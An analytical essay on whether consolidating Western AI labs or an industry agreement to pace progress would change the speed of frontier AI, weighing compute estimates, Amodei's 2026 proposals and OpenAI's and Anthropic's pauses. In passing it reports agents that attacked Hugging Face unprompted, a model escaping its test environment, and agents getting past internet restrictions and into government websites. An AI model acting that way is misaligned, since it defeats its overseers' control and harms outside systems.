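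They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run at the time. A training run that size would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could supply that power by giving the project priority over other customers.

Berg and Ho expected the project to bring a run of this size forward by about two years, compared with compute growth of fourfold a year. If compute instead grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029, and the project would be only about 15 months ahead. Nobody started the project in 2025, so the end of 2027 is no longer a realistic date for the run.

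Government money would also matter less than it seemed to then, because AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, roughly four times the Apollo figure. The main thing a national project could still add is consolidation, which Berg and Ho think would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and move scaling forward by about a year. That is close to the estimate for merging four equal labs.

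### What the ten months leave out

The example counts only the size of the final training run. According to Denain and Wu, only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion of compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. Epoch AI estimated the cost of those runs and subtracted it from reported spending to get the other $4.5 billion.

The merged lab could gain more from no longer repeating experiments than from pooling compute. Suppose each of the four labs has 10 units of compute and uses 1 for final runs and 9 for research. Together they have 4 units for final runs and 36 for research. If a quarter of the research repeats what another of the four has already done, the merged lab can learn just as much with 27 units and use the other 9 for final runs. It then has 13 units for final runs, compared with 1 for each separate lab.

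| Situation before the merger | Gain in compute for final runs | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| The largest lab has half the total | 2 | 5 months |
| The largest lab has 40% of the total | 2.5 | 7 months |
| Four equal labs | 4 | 10 months |
| Four equal labs, with a quarter of their research duplicated | 13 | 19 months |

The quarter is made up, and nobody outside the labs knows the real figure. Larger final runs may also need larger experiments first, which would use up some of the savings. But the last row shows why someone who believes the labs duplicate a lot of work would expect a merger to gain much more than ten months. The labs could also get part of this benefit without merging by publishing their results, including the failures. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost.

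A merged lab would also have all four labs' unpublished methods. If each lab knew a different way to save compute, using them all could help a great deal. But Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements often overlap. The labs may also have discovered many of the same tricks, which would leave less to share.

However, the merged lab would have no close rival, and its backers might see less reason to keep spending. If separate labs would have increased their compute fivefold a year, the merged lab would stay ahead of them for about six years with fourfold annual growth, but for less than three with threefold growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists changes in regulation and investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for AI's growth to depart from its trend, and a merger of the leading labs could easily affect both.

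But rivalry doesn't always produce bigger training runs. OpenAI could have spent more time and compute on GPT-5's later training, and Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure is probably why OpenAI chose not to. A lab without competitors might have trained a better model and released it later.

Losing diversity could slow progress more than losing rivalry would, but the delay is harder to estimate in months. Four labs that all use transformers still take different approaches to data and reinforcement learning. A single management could keep four teams on four approaches, as General Groves did with uranium enrichment. It could also move everyone to the approach that looks best, and then no other large lab would be testing an alternative that might reveal a mistake.

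Merging the labs would itself take time, because they use different software and partly different chips, and one training run would have to work across all of them. Berg and Ho also warn that a very large run needs smaller trial runs first, which are hard to speed up. If reorganising took six months, it would use up more than half of the ten-month head start.

### Would one Western project get there sooner?

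Forethought considers many of these effects and also how China might respond. China could merge its own labs, and might do it more efficiently. It could also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean less innovation. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of these effects, so its list shows that a merger could backfire but not how likely that is.

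A faster American project might lead to a slower approach to AGI later. If the United States were far ahead of China, it could stop to work on safety at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. That works only if the people in charge are willing to stop. A government that had justified the project as a race against China might find stopping politically difficult.

A merger would also remove most of the race between Western companies, though teams inside one project can compete too. Forethought notes that competition has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could perhaps reduce the race while keeping these benefits.

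Forethought's best guess is that a single Western AGI project would be bad overall, mainly because the researchers worry it would give too much power to a few people. They say the answer is very uncertain, and their guess doesn't imply that the project would be slow.

They also suggest arrangements between today's separate labs and a full merger. In one, a central project would do only the pre-training and safety tests, then let several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. This could work quite well for speed, since pre-training is where pooled chips help most directly, and the companies could still try different kinds of later training. In another, which is close to what Amodei proposed in 2026, the companies would stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

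### The case for slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that in July a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

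Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is legally difficult because competition law restricts what rivals can agree about their products, and he wanted governments to help.

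The argument that coordination would slow progress depends on rivalry making labs go faster than they would otherwise choose to. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others, so it keeps going even if its leaders would like more time. If all the labs slowed down together, none would lose its place. People who hold this view think coordination matters a great deal, as supporters of a national project do, but they expect it to slow progress. Someone who thinks progress simply follows the supply of chips would expect an agreement to have much less effect unless it also limited how labs could use the chips.

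The other leading labs were broadly supportive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. He had just told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding new abilities might reduce misuse but would do little about AI that speeds up research inside a lab.

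Governments were less keen. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain from rules that keep it in the lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules would slow progress. Other critics thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common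 Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### How much time could an agreement buy?

If the leading lab is three months ahead and stops for a year, its nearest rival catches up after three months and carries on, so the pause delays the frontier by only three months. If both labs stop, the delay lasts until a third lab catches up. An agreement to pause can therefore delay the frontier by about the length of the pause or the participants' lead over the best lab outside the agreement, whichever is shorter.

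Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models become dangerously capable. But he also writes that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By this reasoning, one lab acting alone could delay dangerous models by a few months, and all the American labs together could delay them by 6 to 12. A two-year delay would require China's agreement or a longer lead. This helps explain why Amodei also wants tighter chip export controls and protection against distillation, which The Indian Express describes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

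The limit could be too low, because followers learn from leaders. If Chinese labs depend on American models for training data or for evidence of what works, they would also slow down if American labs stopped. If they mostly need chips, they would catch up on schedule. So the delay from a slowdown depends on how much followers copy leaders, which is uncertain and also affects the usual lag between labs.

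A pause can also delay progress by less time than it lasts. A lab that stops training but keeps buying chips can run experiments during the pause and start a larger training run afterward. Amodei's later proposal partly deals with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he outlined a law for frontier companies. Instead of capping compute, it would let an agency block the training or use of models beyond certain levels of ability until safety had improved enough. Diario TI notes in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that he didn't suggest what those levels should be.

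The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a lab produced such a model every four months and could do nothing useful while waiting, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working. A two-week wait probably changes the overall pace very little, but it gives researchers time to examine a model before they rely on it.

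OpenAI answered the same day with its own essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended competition as a source of innovation but wanted shared limits so that cautious labs wouldn't fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested measuring a model's ability partly by perplexity, or how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and the essay proposes no means of enforcement, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Without a common measure, a lab couldn't easily tell whether a rival was keeping to the limits.

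### What happened when labs paused alone

Rivalry does not completely control the pace, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work in 2026 without waiting for competitors to stop. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that OpenAI expected its releases to slow down too. But the main pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

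OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again later that month, after one of its agents found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, and others got into government websites without permission. By the end of November it was still unclear whether this pause had ended. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

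Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It says no incident caused the delay. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work.

These pauses show that a lab can slow down without an agreement. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the two OpenAI pauses followed serious security failures that the company could hardly have ignored. Both companies' statements fit the view that rivalry puts a lab that stops at a disadvantage. But the companies also have an interest in saying so, because it makes their pauses look more generous and supports their case for binding their competitors.

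Rivals' behavior is less open to that problem. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website. Even if that is right, Google had probably trained them before it knew about the latest pauses, so the releases don't show whether it would have slowed down under an agreement. Punto Informatico notes in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* that Anthropic itself, like its competitors, kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown by November, though it can't yet reflect a training run that Anthropic has put off until January.

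The companies had other reasons to pause or hurry. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A pause in training would have cost it less because it could have used the chips to serve customers instead. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and investors might punish a lab for being either slow or reckless.

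Companies that want to make the race safer may also speed it up. Amodei believes a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to build superintelligence in order to improve how others build it. He also thinks evaluators have not received all the access the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect their secrets. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, but rivals have less reason to trust a promise to slow down if the researchers can't see enough to check it.

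Anthropic's next decision should be more informative than the earlier pauses. Amodei says the company will extend its delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January. If it extends the delay while rivals continue to train larger models, competition affects its pace less than he suggests. If it resumes on time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because the work was finished or because rivals were too close.
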